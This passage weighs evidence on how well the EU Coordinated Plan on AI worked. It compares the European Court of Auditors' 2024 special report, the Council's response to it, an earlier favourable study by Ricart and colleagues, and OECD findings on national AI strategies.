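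The Member States' governments took a similar position in the Council of the European Union's *Council Conclusions on the European Court of Auditors' Special Report No 08/2024* (2024). They noted the finding of "limited effects", agreed that the 2018 targets were out of date and called for a revision of the Coordinated Plan. But they warned that prescriptive national targets, which they would have had to meet themselves, could distort investment.

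Two years before the audit, Jorge Ricart and colleagues reached a much more favourable conclusion, that the EU and its Member States were "on the right track". They based this on national strategies, recovery plans and other policy documents, and on comments from national contact points. Their counts often include measures that governments had only planned. They also left countries without a strategy out of several analyses, which probably made the overall results look better. The evidence supports the claim that governments were adopting the kinds of policy recommended in the plan, but it is too weak to show that the policies worked.

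The auditors were independent of the Commission and looked at coordination and funding, but their evidence on research support stopped in 2022 and on regulation in 2023. The Council of the European Union noted that they could not take account of the final AI Act or the Commission's new AI Office, which opened in February 2024. They also assessed the Commission's contribution, so their verdict does not rule out good progress in individual countries.

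The OECD's findings partly support both judgements. Of the 27 Member States, 21 said they had considered the Coordinated Plan in at least some parts of their strategies. Yet the OECD found that domestic agendas still largely determined national policies, with little structured cooperation across borders outside a few areas such as cloud computing, supercomputers and genomic data. National authorities also wanted more practical guidance on how to reach the plan's goals. The European Commission's *New OECD-EC Report* states that the Commission paid for this study. The Commission had no obvious interest in a finding that its plan had changed so little, which makes the OECD's support for this part of the auditors' criticism more convincing.
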